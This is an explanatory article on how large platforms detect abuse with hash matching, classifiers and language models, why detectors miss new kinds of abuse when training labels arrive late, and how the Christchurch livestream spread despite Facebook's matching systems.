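# Automated content moderation at large platforms: why detectors struggle when labelled examples of new abuse arrive late

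## How large platforms detect abuse and where training labels come from

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules and acting on posts that break them. A few volunteers can read everything on a small forum, but Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube receive far too many posts for that. They rely mainly on software to find violations, and human reviewers see only a small share of what is posted. Most of this software depends on labels, which are recorded judgements, usually by trained people, that an item does or does not break a given rule. Engineers build a detector by fitting it to thousands of labelled items or more. When a new kind of abuse appears, nobody has labelled any examples of it yet, so the detector tends to miss much of it until someone does.

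TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026. The company removed about 188.3 million of them, or 0.4%, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a news story on TikTok's enforcement report. Automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations, but a person may still decide what happens to a video that software has found. Better figures on decisions come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, requires the largest services to report how much they automate. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads there in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today, which cited the company's disclosure.

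Users of Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, produced hundreds of billions of items in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of them, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings. Automation carried out 19.3 million of them, or 81%. Spam made up nearly half of these removals, and 99% of spam removals were automatic. Without spam, the automated share drops to 66%. It was 94% for adult nudity, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. People therefore still made many or most of the decisions where a rule depends on who is speaking to whom and what they mean. The automated shares have probably risen since, because Meta has begun to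 replace reviewers with large language models (LLMs), general-purpose models trained on vast amounts of text.

### The path of a post

Under the DSA, platforms file their reasons for moderation decisions in a public database. One entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details*, concerns a video posted on TikTok on 8 May 2026. TikTok acted against the video under its misinformation rule and said it had detected the violation automatically.

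Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023), in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, interviewed platforms and moderation vendors for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Most of those they spoke to pass each uploaded item through many separate systems and attach a tag for whatever each system finds. Ordinary program rules then either block the item or send it to a reviewer, depending on its tags.

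The simplest of these systems look for copies of known material. Hash matching reduces a known image, video or text to a short string of data, called a hash, and compares the hash of every new upload with a stored list of these hashes. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) explains that platforms can't use the hashes that secure software downloads, because those change completely if one pixel changes colour, so a watermark or a crop would defeat them. Platforms instead use perceptual hashes, which change only a little when the file changes a little. These record features a viewer would notice, such as the corners in an image or the pattern of frequencies in a recording.

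The attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 was a hard public test of hash matching. The gunman streamed the killings live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours people tried to upload versions of the video at least 1.5 million times, and Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of these at upload. Within hours it had added hashes of around 800 different versions to a database that it shares with other companies. Some 300,000 uploads still got past the block, even though the video was already known. Hash matching cannot detect material that nobody has identified, because the database has no hash to compare it with.

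Keyword lists and behaviour rules need no training data either. A keyword list catches any post that contains a forbidden string, even inside an innocent word. It misses deliberate misspellings, so someone must keep updating the list as users work out what is on it. Errors of this kind can spread fast. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) illustrates how far one automated mistake can reach with a case from March 2021, when a fault at Twitter led to suspensions of up to 12 hours for people who had posted the word "Memphis". The exact mechanism never became public. Behaviour rules ignore the wording of posts. For example, Facebook limits how fast an account can post or perform other actions, which hampers bots whatever they post but doesn't stop a person who posts abuse at a normal pace.

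A classifier is a model that scores how likely each item is to break a particular rule. Gorwa and colleagues divide the field mainly into matching and prediction. Matching checks whether two files show the same thing. Prediction places an item with no earlier copy into a category such as spam or hate speech, using patterns the model has learned from many labelled examples. Meta says this gives AI "the potential to identify certain violations it has never seen before". AI has that potential with new posts that resemble old ones, but much less of it with posts that resemble nothing in the training data.

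The platform acts on a post when its score exceeds a threshold, and there can be more than one threshold. In an example from TSPA, the platform removes anything that scores over 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for a reviewer. Meta's systems can also demote a post so that fewer people see it. Meta ranks its review queue by the severity of the suspected violation, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

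To moderate with an LLM, engineers give it the written rule and the post, and ask whether the rule forbids the post. This requires no labelled examples (zero-shot detection) or only a handful (few-shot), whereas earlier classifiers needed thousands (*The History of Automated Text Moderation*, 2023). The same history dates reasonable zero-shot performance to GPT-3 in 2020 and very good performance on many tasks to ChatGPT in 2022. In January 2025, Meta announced that it had begun using LLMs for a second opinion before some enforcement actions (Kayyali, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta credits LLMs deployed to close gaps in enforcement with reducing views of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of all content views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

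Nudity is an old category with a settled rule and many labels, so this result provides little evidence about new abuse. An LLM removes the need for examples, but somebody still has to write a rule that covers the abuse, and the platform has to send the right posts to the model.

Users supply the remaining checks by reporting posts and appealing the removal of their own. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about removed posts and restored 786,000, roughly a third. Across platforms in the EU, users contested 165 million decisions in two years and won 30% of the time, according to European Commission figures that Agence Europe reported in February 2026. People who appeal are a self-selected group, so these figures don't show the error rate for all removals.

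### How engineers train a classifier

Keller's (2022) Stanford primer, *Automated Content Moderation*, divides a classifier's development into stages from design to deployment, each with a trade-off. Interviews by Winder and colleagues show how these stages work at large companies. Work usually starts when the policy team, which writes the platform's rules, adds or changes a rule. Data scientists then gather labelled examples of content that fits the new definition, and consult the policy team repeatedly to keep the model close to what the rule means.

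During training, the model scores an example, and the training program measures how far the score is from the label, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The program repeats this over the whole set of examples until the error stops shrinking.

Many platforms convert each post into an embedding before it enters this process. An embedding is a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, where items with similar meanings sit close together. So a new insult that people use in the same way as an old one will land near it and get a high score. A fraud with a new story and vocabulary may land where the training set had no violations, or no examples at all, and there the score means little. Winder and colleagues call such regions gaps, and note that large models have more of them and need more data to fill them.

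Before Meta lets a new model remove content, it runs a trial in which the model only logs what it would have done. Reviewers check those decisions against current posts, because a model can do well on its historical training data and badly on newer content. After launch, engineers track the number of removals, the number of appeals and the share of appeals that succeed.

Large platforms told Winder and colleagues that they can turn a sample of live content into a usable model within days. That time is counted from when the platform has a policy and people ready to label, so it excludes the time needed to notice the abuse and decide what to forbid.

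### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the detector flags. Both depend on the threshold for flagging, and precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that break the rule. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million posts break a rule (a base rate of 0.1%), and a classifier flags 80% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It therefore flags 800 posts correctly and 999 wrongly, which gives a precision of about 44%.

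| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 800 | 999 | 1,799 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 998,001 | 998,201 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is 800 out of 1,799, about 44%, so more than half of the posts the classifier flags are innocent, even though it wrongly flags only one innocent post in a thousand. If the abuse were ten times as common, the same classifier would have a precision of 89%. New abuse is often rare when it starts, so even a good detector produces many false alarms for each correct one at that stage.

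If the engineers raise the threshold and the classifier flags 500 of the violations and only 50 innocent posts, precision rises to 91% and recall falls to 50%. Which threshold is better depends on the rule and on what the platform does with a flagged post.

Overall accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier sorts correctly, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the table scores 99.9%, but so would a program that never flagged anything. Kayyali warns that a platform could tell a lawmaker its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean any of these measures.

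Real base rates are in this region or lower. The nearest published figure is prevalence, which counts views of rule-breaking content rather than items. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, it was 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta put the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. TikTok reported 97.6% for its automated decisions in the EU for the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. The two companies may well count differently, so the gap does not show that TikTok's systems are better.

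An average can also hide large differences between languages. Meta publishes the share of automated removals that it later reversed. For ordinary Facebook posts in the first half of 2025, this ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. Part of the variation may come from how readily people appeal in each country. None of these figures measures recall, which is much harder to estimate than precision because the company has to know about the violations it missed, rather than just recheck what it removed.

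### Where the labels come from

Many training labels are a by-product of ordinary review. When a reviewer at Meta finds that a post breaks the rules, they also record which policy it breaks. Engineers use that record to train classifiers, and it also helps extend the lists of known material used for matching. These labels take little extra work, because the reviewer had to decide anyway, and they come from people who know the policy well.

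Platforms also pay people to label content specifically for training and testing. Winder and colleagues found that some platforms have dedicated teams of trained annotators who work with outside specialists such as psychologists, and that some curate a reference set for each policy. Labelling video is slow because annotators may go through it frame by frame. Other companies send the task to contractors or to crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers know the policy less well. One remedy is to have several people label the same item and take a vote. To save effort, engineers often choose items on which the current model is unsure, a technique called active learning, because the model learns more from those labels than from another easy case.

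Reports and appeals are plentiful but unreliable as labels. Reports are therefore more useful for choosing which posts to review than for labelling them. Facebook users in the EU submitted about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025, and about 19% led Meta to remove the post or restrict access to it. Some users misunderstand the rules, and others deliberately file false reports. TSPA describes scammers who used mass false reports to get Instagram accounts suspended, hoping to take over the usernames.

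Appeals add a second human review. Authors can contest a removal, and people who reported a post can contest a decision to leave it up, so appeals can correct errors in both directions. In the same six months, Facebook received 1.94 million appeals of the second kind about ordinary posts and removed about 190,000 posts as a result.

These sources feed a loop in which the classifier and user reports select posts for review, reviewers label them, and engineers retrain the classifier on the labels, after which it selects the next posts. This works well for familiar abuse because reviewers spend their time on likely violations and the classifier improves with each round. But the labels are concentrated among posts the classifier already scores highly. TSPA warns that this is a source of bias, because if the classifier wrongly gives one kind of post high scores, more of those posts go to review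 and retraining can reinforce the error. The loop also produces few labels for posts the classifier scores low.

To find abuse that detectors miss, platforms also have people label random samples of live content, but violations are too rare for this to catch much. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule, a random sample of 10,000 posts will contain about ten violations in total, and quite possibly none of a kind that appeared last week. If the detector gives a post of that new kind a low score, the post may never reach a human labeller unless someone reports it.

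## Why a detector trained on past examples misses new abuse

Abuse can fall outside a classifier's training data by using new words. In 2019, during the debate about migrants at the southern border of the United States, people began to attack migrants by talking about "the caravan" and using coined words such as "caravandals". *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey written at Facebook, gives "caravandals" as an example of a word unknown to enforcement systems.

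A classifier trained before 2019 had no example that linked the word to abuse. Modern language models break an unfamiliar word into pieces, so "vandals" might have raised the score a little. But the rest of the post would probably be about borders and politicians, and most training posts on those subjects were harmless. If the score stays below the threshold, the platform takes no action and doesn't send the post to a reviewer. Unless a user reports it, the post won't have a label in the next round of training either.

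In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) saw the same failure in tweets about an Australian cooking show. The annotators knew the show and had labelled attacks on two contestants, Kat and Andre, as sexist, but these names rarely appeared in the classifier's training data. The classifier missed a tweet whose author wanted to slap Kat's face with a spatula, but caught one that complained of "bitchy blondes". The researchers guess that it could not connect the names alone with gender or abuse.

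### Changes in content and changes in the correct label

Researchers call this kind of change concept drift. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) defines it as a difference between two dates in the joint distribution p(X, y), which describes how often each combination of a post's content, X, and its correct label, y, occurs. Since p(X, y) = p(X) × p(y | X), drift can come from a change in what people post, p(X), or in the label that a given post should get, p(y | X).

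If only the content changes, the drift is called virtual. "Caravandals" and the hate speech against Asian people that followed the outbreak of COVID-19 are examples. A rule against attacks on ethnic groups already covers such posts, but their words and targets are new. Justen and colleagues think virtual drift is the more likely type in comment moderation. It also includes changes in how common abuse is. Some of the new wording comes from offenders trying to evade detection, and some reflects current events.

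Real drift means that the correct label for the same content changes, for instance because the platform has changed its rule. Halevy and colleagues give the example of political advertising, whose definition often changes. After a change, an advertisement for solar panels may need a different label even though its text is unchanged. Engineers can respond to virtual drift by adding new examples, because the old labels are still correct. After real drift, they have to find and correct the old labels that are now wrong, or the classifier will keep learning the old rule.

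Words that acquire a second meaning fall somewhere between the two. "Gammon", a cut of ham, became a political insult in Britain. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) presents a lexicon of 19 English words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", that have gained a derogatory sense while keeping a harmless one. The moderation rule hasn't changed, but a short post that uses such a word may now need a different label. Adding "snowflake" to a blocklist would also flag posts about the weather. A classifier can often use context to tell which sense is meant, but some users keep the context ambiguous on purpose.

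### How label delay works

Label delay is the time between an item appearing and its label becoming available to train a detector. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it formally for models that keep training as new data arrives. At each time step t, the model receives a batch of new items and has to classify them at once. At the same step, annotators return the labels for the batch from step t − d, where d is the delay. The model therefore has to classify items from step t when the newest labelled items it can learn from are from step t − d.

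With weekly steps and labels that arrive eight weeks late, today's classifier has learned only from abuse at least eight weeks old. This is harmless if abuse hardly changes in eight weeks. The description also makes the platforms' task look easier than it is, because every item in it eventually gets a label, while most posts on a large platform never do.

An invented example shows what a new variant does to overall performance. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% on the variants in its training data and 20% on a new one. If the new variant makes up a share s of all the abuse, overall recall is

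(1 − s) × 90% + s × 20%.

As the new variant grows from a tenth of the abuse to half, overall recall falls from 83% to 55%. Out of 1,000 violating posts at that point, the classifier misses 50 of the old kind and 400 of the new, even though its recall on each kind has not changed.

Now suppose that the variant lasts six weeks and labels take eight. The first labels arrive two weeks after people have stopped posting the variant, so recall stays at 20% throughout and retraining comes too late to raise it. If labels took three weeks and engineers could retrain the classifier immediately, the better version would be in place for the last three weeks. Recall over the six weeks would then be 55%, assuming an even flow of posts.

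If a variant lasts L weeks and the retrained classifier arrives after a delay of D weeks, the classifier is available for a fraction 1 − D/L of the variant's life, or none of it if D is at least L. For a six-week variant, cutting the delay from twelve weeks to eight therefore gains nothing, while cutting it from four weeks to two doubles the protected time. Real campaigns may be busiest at the start, which would make the gain smaller than the formula suggests. Late labels still have some value if the variant returns or the next one resembles it.

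### What happens to abuse that nobody has labelled

Training a detector requires harmless examples as well as violations. An easy way to get harmless examples is to randomly sample posts that nobody has flagged, since nearly all of these are harmless. But a few may be new abuse, and these enter the training data labelled as harmless.

Suppose engineers add 100,000 unflagged posts to the training set as harmless examples when one post in a thousand belongs to a new variant. The training set then contains about 100 examples of the variant wrongly labelled as harmless. If reviewers later supply 50 correct labels, the wrong ones still outnumber them two to one. A classifier using only these labels would score such posts at about 0.33, far below the 0.8 at which the platform in the TSPA's example queues a post for review. Retraining on fresh data can therefore make a classifier worse at detecting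 the new variant. Once someone knows how to recognise the variant, engineers can search for it in the old examples and correct their labels.

Selective labelling, a separate problem, makes a classifier look better than it is because reviewers mostly see posts that the classifier has flagged or a user has reported.

Recall can be misleading when it is measured only on posts that reviewers have confirmed. Suppose users report one in ten of the violations that the same classifier misses. Before the new variant appears, the classifier catches 900 of 1,000 violations and users report 10 more, so its apparent recall is 900 out of 910, or 99%. Once the new variant makes up half of the abuse, the classifier catches 550 of 1,000 and users report 45, so its apparent recall is 550 out of 595, or 92%. True recall has fallen by 35 percentage points, but apparent recall has fallen by only about 7. If users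 don't recognise the new code word and report it less often, apparent recall falls even less.

### Experiments that train on the past and test on later posts

Researchers usually test a classifier on posts drawn at random from the same dataset as its training examples. The training and test posts then come from the same period, so the test contains little that is new to the classifier. To measure how its performance declines over time, researchers have to train it on earlier posts and test it on later ones.

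Justen and colleagues did this with 256,173 comments submitted to one of Germany's largest newspapers between November 2018 and June 2020. The newspaper's moderators had rejected about 17,000 of them. Because the moderators check every comment before publication, the dataset avoids selective labelling, which makes it unusually good for this purpose.

The researchers trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments and tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. They trained one only on earlier comments and the other, the control, on comments from the whole period, excluding the test comments. They compared the two by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are.

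The control scored 0.632 overall and the classifier trained on older data scored 0.590. The gap was 0.04 in November 2019, rose to 0.12 in March 2020 and was still 0.10 in June, when the scores were 0.572 and 0.473. The pandemic probably caused the jump. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in comments from January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in those from March and April.

The control also got worse, from 0.693 in November to 0.572 in June, so outdated training data doesn't explain the whole decline. But only a third of the control's training data came from the test months, and a fully up-to-date classifier might have beaten the older one by more. Both classifiers also used a fixed list of 3,000 frequent words and word pairs, so they couldn't relate a new word to a familiar one, which newer language models can do to some extent.

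In a second experiment, the researchers split the data into five blocks of four months, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks but hardly at all on earlier ones. They suggest this is because people commenting in 2020 still mentioned news stories from 2018, while the 2018 comments were written before the pandemic.

Justen and colleagues also cite an earlier test on Italian tweets, in which the F1 scores of two classifiers fell by 0.23 and 0.28 over six months. The scores fell because false alarms increased, while recall tended to rise, so a drop in F1 alone does not show that a detector is missing more abuse.

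Jin and colleagues split each of five datasets, covering four languages, in two ways. In the random split, training and test posts came from the same period. In the chronological split, they trained the classifier on the earliest 70% of posts and tested it on the latest 15%. Both splits had the same share of abuse. They reported recall on abusive posts separately.

| Dataset | Period covered | Recall on abuse, random split | Recall on abuse, chronological split |
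| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 84.0% | 40.2% |
| Italian tweets, hate against immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 50.4% | 31.4% |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 55.0% | 42.4% |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 83.8% | 77.4% |
| Chinese posts on Weibo, sexism | 8 years | 64.2% | 74.8% |

In the first dataset, recall fell by more than half, while precision on abusive posts rose from 82.6% to 88.0%. The classifier flagged fewer tweets and was right about a larger share of them. A company that tracked only precision or successful appeals would have seen an improvement.

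The drop was that large partly because of how the dataset was collected. Its makers searched for tweets containing certain terms, including one for the cooking show. Most of the abusive tweets in the later part were about the show, which had barely featured in the earlier part. When Jin and colleagues removed words tied to particular topics, the gap in F1 between the two splits shrank from 0.129 to 0.097, so other differences mattered too.

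The Chinese dataset covers the longest period and shows no loss of recall. It deals only with sexism, and its makers searched for general terms such as "feminism". This suggests that new topics reduce recall more than the passing of time does.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small drop in detection. Its authors trained a small classifier on Civil Comments, a large set of news-site reader comments, and set its threshold to catch 85% of toxic comments. It still caught 84.5% in later comments from 2017, even though attacks on people's identity had become more common. A second classifier, trained on a different set of toxic comments, caught only 71% of hate speech that people had written to be difficult for detectors. This test changed the source of the comments rather than their date, but it shows that the drop can be much larger when the content differs sharply.

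### Experiments on the length of the delay

These studies vary the age of the training data but don't test what happens when labels keep arriving late. Botos and colleagues tested this directly, though on photographs. Their model predicted where each photograph in a stream of 39 million was taken. Its accuracy was 20.2% when labels arrived immediately and 11.7% when they arrived 100 steps late, a delay of only 12,800 photographs. A delay of 10 steps caused about half of that loss, while increasing the delay from 50 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points.

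A second dataset, of landmarks, showed the same pattern more strongly, with accuracy falling 7.9 points over the first 10 steps of delay and 1.5 over the next 90. Accuracy fell more evenly on satellite images, which change less over time. One explanation the researchers discuss is that similar images tend to arrive in bursts, so a label is most useful while its burst lasts. Abuse that comes in short campaigns would behave the same way, so a platform that halved a long delay might see little benefit.

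The test on yearbook portraits, where men's appearance changed markedly in the 1970s, is the closest parallel to a new type of abuse. Without a label delay, the model's accuracy dipped slightly and soon recovered. With delays of 10 and 50 steps, it dropped further and recovered later. With a delay of 100 steps, about a third of the whole run, accuracy stagnated until the relevant labels arrived.

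More computing power did not solve the problem. The researchers also tried 12 existing methods that learn from new images before their labels arrive, but none did better overall than simply training on the late labels. Their own method did better on most of the data. It retrains the model on the old labelled images that most resemble the newest unlabelled ones. This recovered 87–100% of the lost accuracy on landmarks and 16–33% on the location task, but almost none on the yearbook portraits. Old labels can substitute for new ones only if the archive contains similar examples, and a really new kind of abuse may have no close match.

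### Whether large language models decay less

An LLM that applies a written rule doesn't have to wait for labels of the new abuse. But the text it learned from ends at a date called its training cutoff. A slur coined after that date is as new to the LLM as to any classifier, unless the surrounding text or the instructions make its meaning clear.

Jin and colleagues tested one LLM, OpenAssistant, without giving it labelled examples. On the English dataset with the cooking show, its F1 was 0.643 on the random sample and 0.715 on the latest tweets, so it showed no decay. The trained classifier fell from 0.876 to 0.747, but still scored slightly higher than the LLM on the latest tweets. The LLM also had an advantage that a platform facing new abuse wouldn't have, because its makers trained it years after people had written the tweets. The later tweets also contained more swearing, which may have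 made them easier to classify.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and reported that most were worse at detecting hate in the later posts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had an F1 of 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 but 0.60 on those from 2022. All of the posts predate GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023, so a lack of recent training data can't be the whole reason. The researchers suggest that models rely on older word associations because these are more common in their training text.

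However, much of the fall occurred because hateful posts became rarer in the sample. This lowers F1 on hateful posts, as it does precision, even if the detector is unchanged. One of the tested models, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post and seems to have called practically everything harmless, so its score on the harmless posts depends on how common they were. That score suggests that hateful posts made up about half of the sample in 2017 and 29% in 2022.

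The published scores also allow a rough estimate of recall, the share of hateful posts a model catches. GPT-4o's recall was about 81% in both years, while its rate of false alarms on harmless posts rose from about 31% to 36%. Recall for FLAN-T5-xl, an older and smaller model, fell from about 74% to 66% on the later posts.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage that left the meaning unchanged. GPT-4o classified 9.4% of the sentences differently after the change, and six of the 20 models classified more than 10% differently. Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier from Google, classified 2.9% differently and had the highest F1 score in this test. Most of the coinages were not slurs, so the experiment measures how often unfamiliar words change a model's classification rather than how often it misses new insults.

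Training an LLM on labelled examples can make its accuracy depend on the date of the posts again. *ParsHate* (2026), a benchmark of Persian hate speech, reports a test of Meta's LLaMA-3 trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023. The model did worse on posts from earlier years, and training on all years together gave steadier results. Because the drop was on older posts, the test is weak evidence about new abuse, but it shows that a modern model can fit one period too closely.

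Franzese and colleagues warn that LLMs without special training tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. If a word turned hateful after the training cutoff, the same bias would presumably cause the opposite error, with the model interpreting the word in its older, harmless sense.

Newer models may also have this problem. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, summarises experiments outside content moderation in which newer models were more capable overall, but their performance often declined faster on questions about the period after their release.

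The decay is probably smaller when a strong LLM applies a written rule, because it has far more general knowledge of language than a classifier trained on one dataset. But none of these moderation tests evaluates a current LLM on a type of abuse that first appeared after its training cutoff. OpenAssistant and GPT-4o are also old by now, and their successors may handle unfamiliar words better.

### Where the time goes

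In the experiments by Botos and colleagues, the delay is only the wait for annotators. On a platform, the delay that matters lasts from the first post of a new kind of abuse until a detector that can find such posts is running. It has five parts, shown here with invented durations.

| Stage | What has to happen | Weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Someone recognises that scattered posts are a new kind of abuse | 3 |
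| Defining | The policy team decides whether a rule covers it, and writes or changes one if necessary | 2 |
| Labelling | Reviewers find and label enough examples | 1 |
| Training | Engineers fit the classifier and test it | 1 |
| Deploying | Engineers set a threshold, run a trial and release the classifier | 1 |

The total is eight weeks. The last three stages may well be faster in practice, since large platforms gave Winder and colleagues an estimate of days. Some stages can also overlap. Reviewers can start collecting examples while the policy team is still debating the rule, although they may have to relabel them if the definition changes.

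Adapting classifiers to a policy change can take longer than adapting them to a single new slur, because several classifiers may depend on the same definition. Halevy and colleagues write that a company can then introduce the new policy slowly, introduce it quickly and make mistakes, or have human reviewers do more of the work until the classifiers are ready.

If the platform uses an LLM with a written rule, it can skip most of the labelling and training. In the invented example, this cuts the total time from eight weeks to six, which is still too late for a variant that lasts six weeks. If an existing rule covers the variant, as a rule against attacks on ethnic groups would cover "caravandals", the policy team has little to define. The LLM could then be in use after four weeks, in time for the variant's last two weeks.

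## Noticing new abuse and containing it before a detector exists

A platform can't write a rule against a new kind of abuse, or collect examples of it, until its staff know about it. Classifiers help little at this stage, so staff have to learn of the abuse from users, unusual activity on the platform or people outside the company. They can then block copies of what they have found and restrict some features, long before engineers have trained a detector.

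### Where the first warning comes from

User reports can arrive within seconds, since anyone who sees a post can send one. Whether one arrives depends on how many people see the post and how likely each of them is to report it. If every viewer independently reports with probability q, the chance of at least one report after n views is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If one viewer in a thousand reported a post (an invented rate), the chance of at least one report would be 18% after 200 views and 98% after 4,000. Real viewers are less likely to report at the start. The first people to see a coded insult or a violent video often belong to its intended audience and don't want to report it. Victims of a new fraud may not realise anything is wrong until their money has gone.

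Platforms also judge most reports to be false alarms, as Facebook's figures for the EU showed. Users may find no suitable category for a new kind of abuse in the reporting menu, so they pick different ones and their reports end up in different queues. Staff can learn more from reports by looking for posts that the classifier scored low but reviewers removed after a report. A rise in these posts suggests that the classifier is missing something.

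Unusual posting patterns can signal new abuse before anyone understands the posts. Software can count how often a link, phrase or soundtrack appears each hour, or how many new accounts post the same thing, and raise an alarm when the count is far above normal. This could catch a fast-starting campaign within an hour, but it works badly for abuse that starts small. A phrase that goes from two uses a day to twenty has grown tenfold, but among the more than 450 million videos TikTok users publish each day, many harmless phrases grow that much by chance. If software checks a million phrases every hour and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmless spike, staff would get about ten false alarms an hour, or 240 a day, plus more from football matches and new songs.

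Staff can check such alarms faster if software first groups similar posts. It converts the posts into embeddings, groups those that lie close together and picks out any group that is growing quickly or did not exist last week. If 500 of ten million posts belong to a new variant, a random sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.5 of them and would have a 61% chance of containing none. If the software puts 400 of the 500 into one group of 600 posts, a reviewer who opens 20 posts from that group will see about 13 violations.

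The variant needs enough posts to form a group, though, and may never do so if the people posting it all use their own words. Most new groups will be jokes, chain letters or news. Posts that condemn an attack can also land in the same group as posts that celebrate it, because they share vocabulary, so a person still has to read some of them.

Outside researchers often know a subculture better than a platform's reviewers do. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE) and a Greek human rights group reported videos to TikTok, which removed 37 videos and seven accounts, according to GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026). Some of the videos recreated mass shootings in the video game BONELAB. A recreation contains none of the original footage, so a hash of the original video wouldn't match it, and a reviewer has to know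 the attack to recognise the recreation. But researchers work slowly and cover only the groups they study, and 37 videos is a very small number compared with the 188 million that TikTok removes in a quarter.

A platform can also mishandle a correct report. Five years after the Christchurch attack, Squire searched for copies of videos that three attackers had made of their own crimes, for *Digital Threat Report*, a Southern Poverty Law Center study. The center reported 13 copies to X (formerly Twitter). After 17 days X replied that none broke its rules, and it removed 12 only when the center asked for comment. Vimeo removed six copies of the Christchurch video within a day. These videos were already notorious, so X's problem was handling reports rather than recognising new abuse.

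To speed up the handling of illegal content, the DSA lets national regulators name expert organisations as trusted flaggers, and platforms must deal with their notices first. Regulators can suspend a flagger that sends too many inaccurate notices. The scheme doesn't cover posts that are legal but break a platform's own rules, and a good deal of new abuse consists of such posts.

News and calls from the police are probably the best warning of an offline attack, because staff learn what to look for before they find any copies of the footage. The warning can come late, though. The New Yorker's *Inside the Team at Facebook That Dealt with the Christchurch Shooting* (2019) opens with an employee in Texas who read about the attack in his Facebook feed about two hours after it happened, although colleagues may have known sooner. Early news reports can also be wrong, and a platform that acts on them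 may block footage of an unrelated event. Journalists may not write about a new slur or fraud until it has circulated for months.

### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed part of the attack on Facebook Live. By then, Facebook had spent nearly three years building a counterterrorism team and training software to find extremist propaganda, according to VICE's *Facebook Went to War Against White Supremacist Terror After Christchurch*.

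The company's own account comes mainly from *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), by Guy Rosen, then its vice president of product management. The 17-minute broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it had ended.

Facebook had a fast queue for reports about live video. The queue also covered broadcasts that had recently ended, but only when a user reported them for suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video gave another reason, as did several later users, so their reports went through different procedures. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. A user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site before anyone alerted the company.

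Facebook's classifiers did not flag the stream either. Rosen explains that Facebook had plenty of training examples for nudity, terrorist propaganda and other graphic violence, but not for a killer filming from his own point of view. The graphic violence classifier gave the stream a relatively low score, according to an internal document from June 2019 described in Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*.

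Lowering the threshold would have flagged many video game streams, because games can look much like a real shooting. Rosen worried that reviewers might miss a real attack among thousands of these streams. Facebook had millions of live broadcasts a day at the time. If there were two million, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would have sent reviewers 2,000 harmless broadcasts a day, even though nearly all days had no attack.

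After removing the video, Facebook hashed it to block copies, according to Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* (2019). Of the 1.5 million copies it found in the first 24 hours, Facebook stopped about 80% at upload. The true share was probably a little lower, because the total leaves out copies that nobody found. Squire cites an NBC News report that dozens of copies were still on Facebook six months later, some of them from the first week.

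### Why altered copies got through

Rosen says roughly 300,000 copies got past the block because there were so many different versions of the video. Some people worked together to edit and re-upload it in ways meant to defeat detection. A broader group unintentionally made matching harder by filming a television or computer screen with a phone, recording their own screens, or cutting the video into new formats for their websites.

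Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but these were large. A phone pointed at a television captures the edge of the set, a slanted picture and different colours. Many of the screen recordings also showed a browser's bookmarks toolbar. After enough changes like these, the copy's hash no longer resembles the original's.

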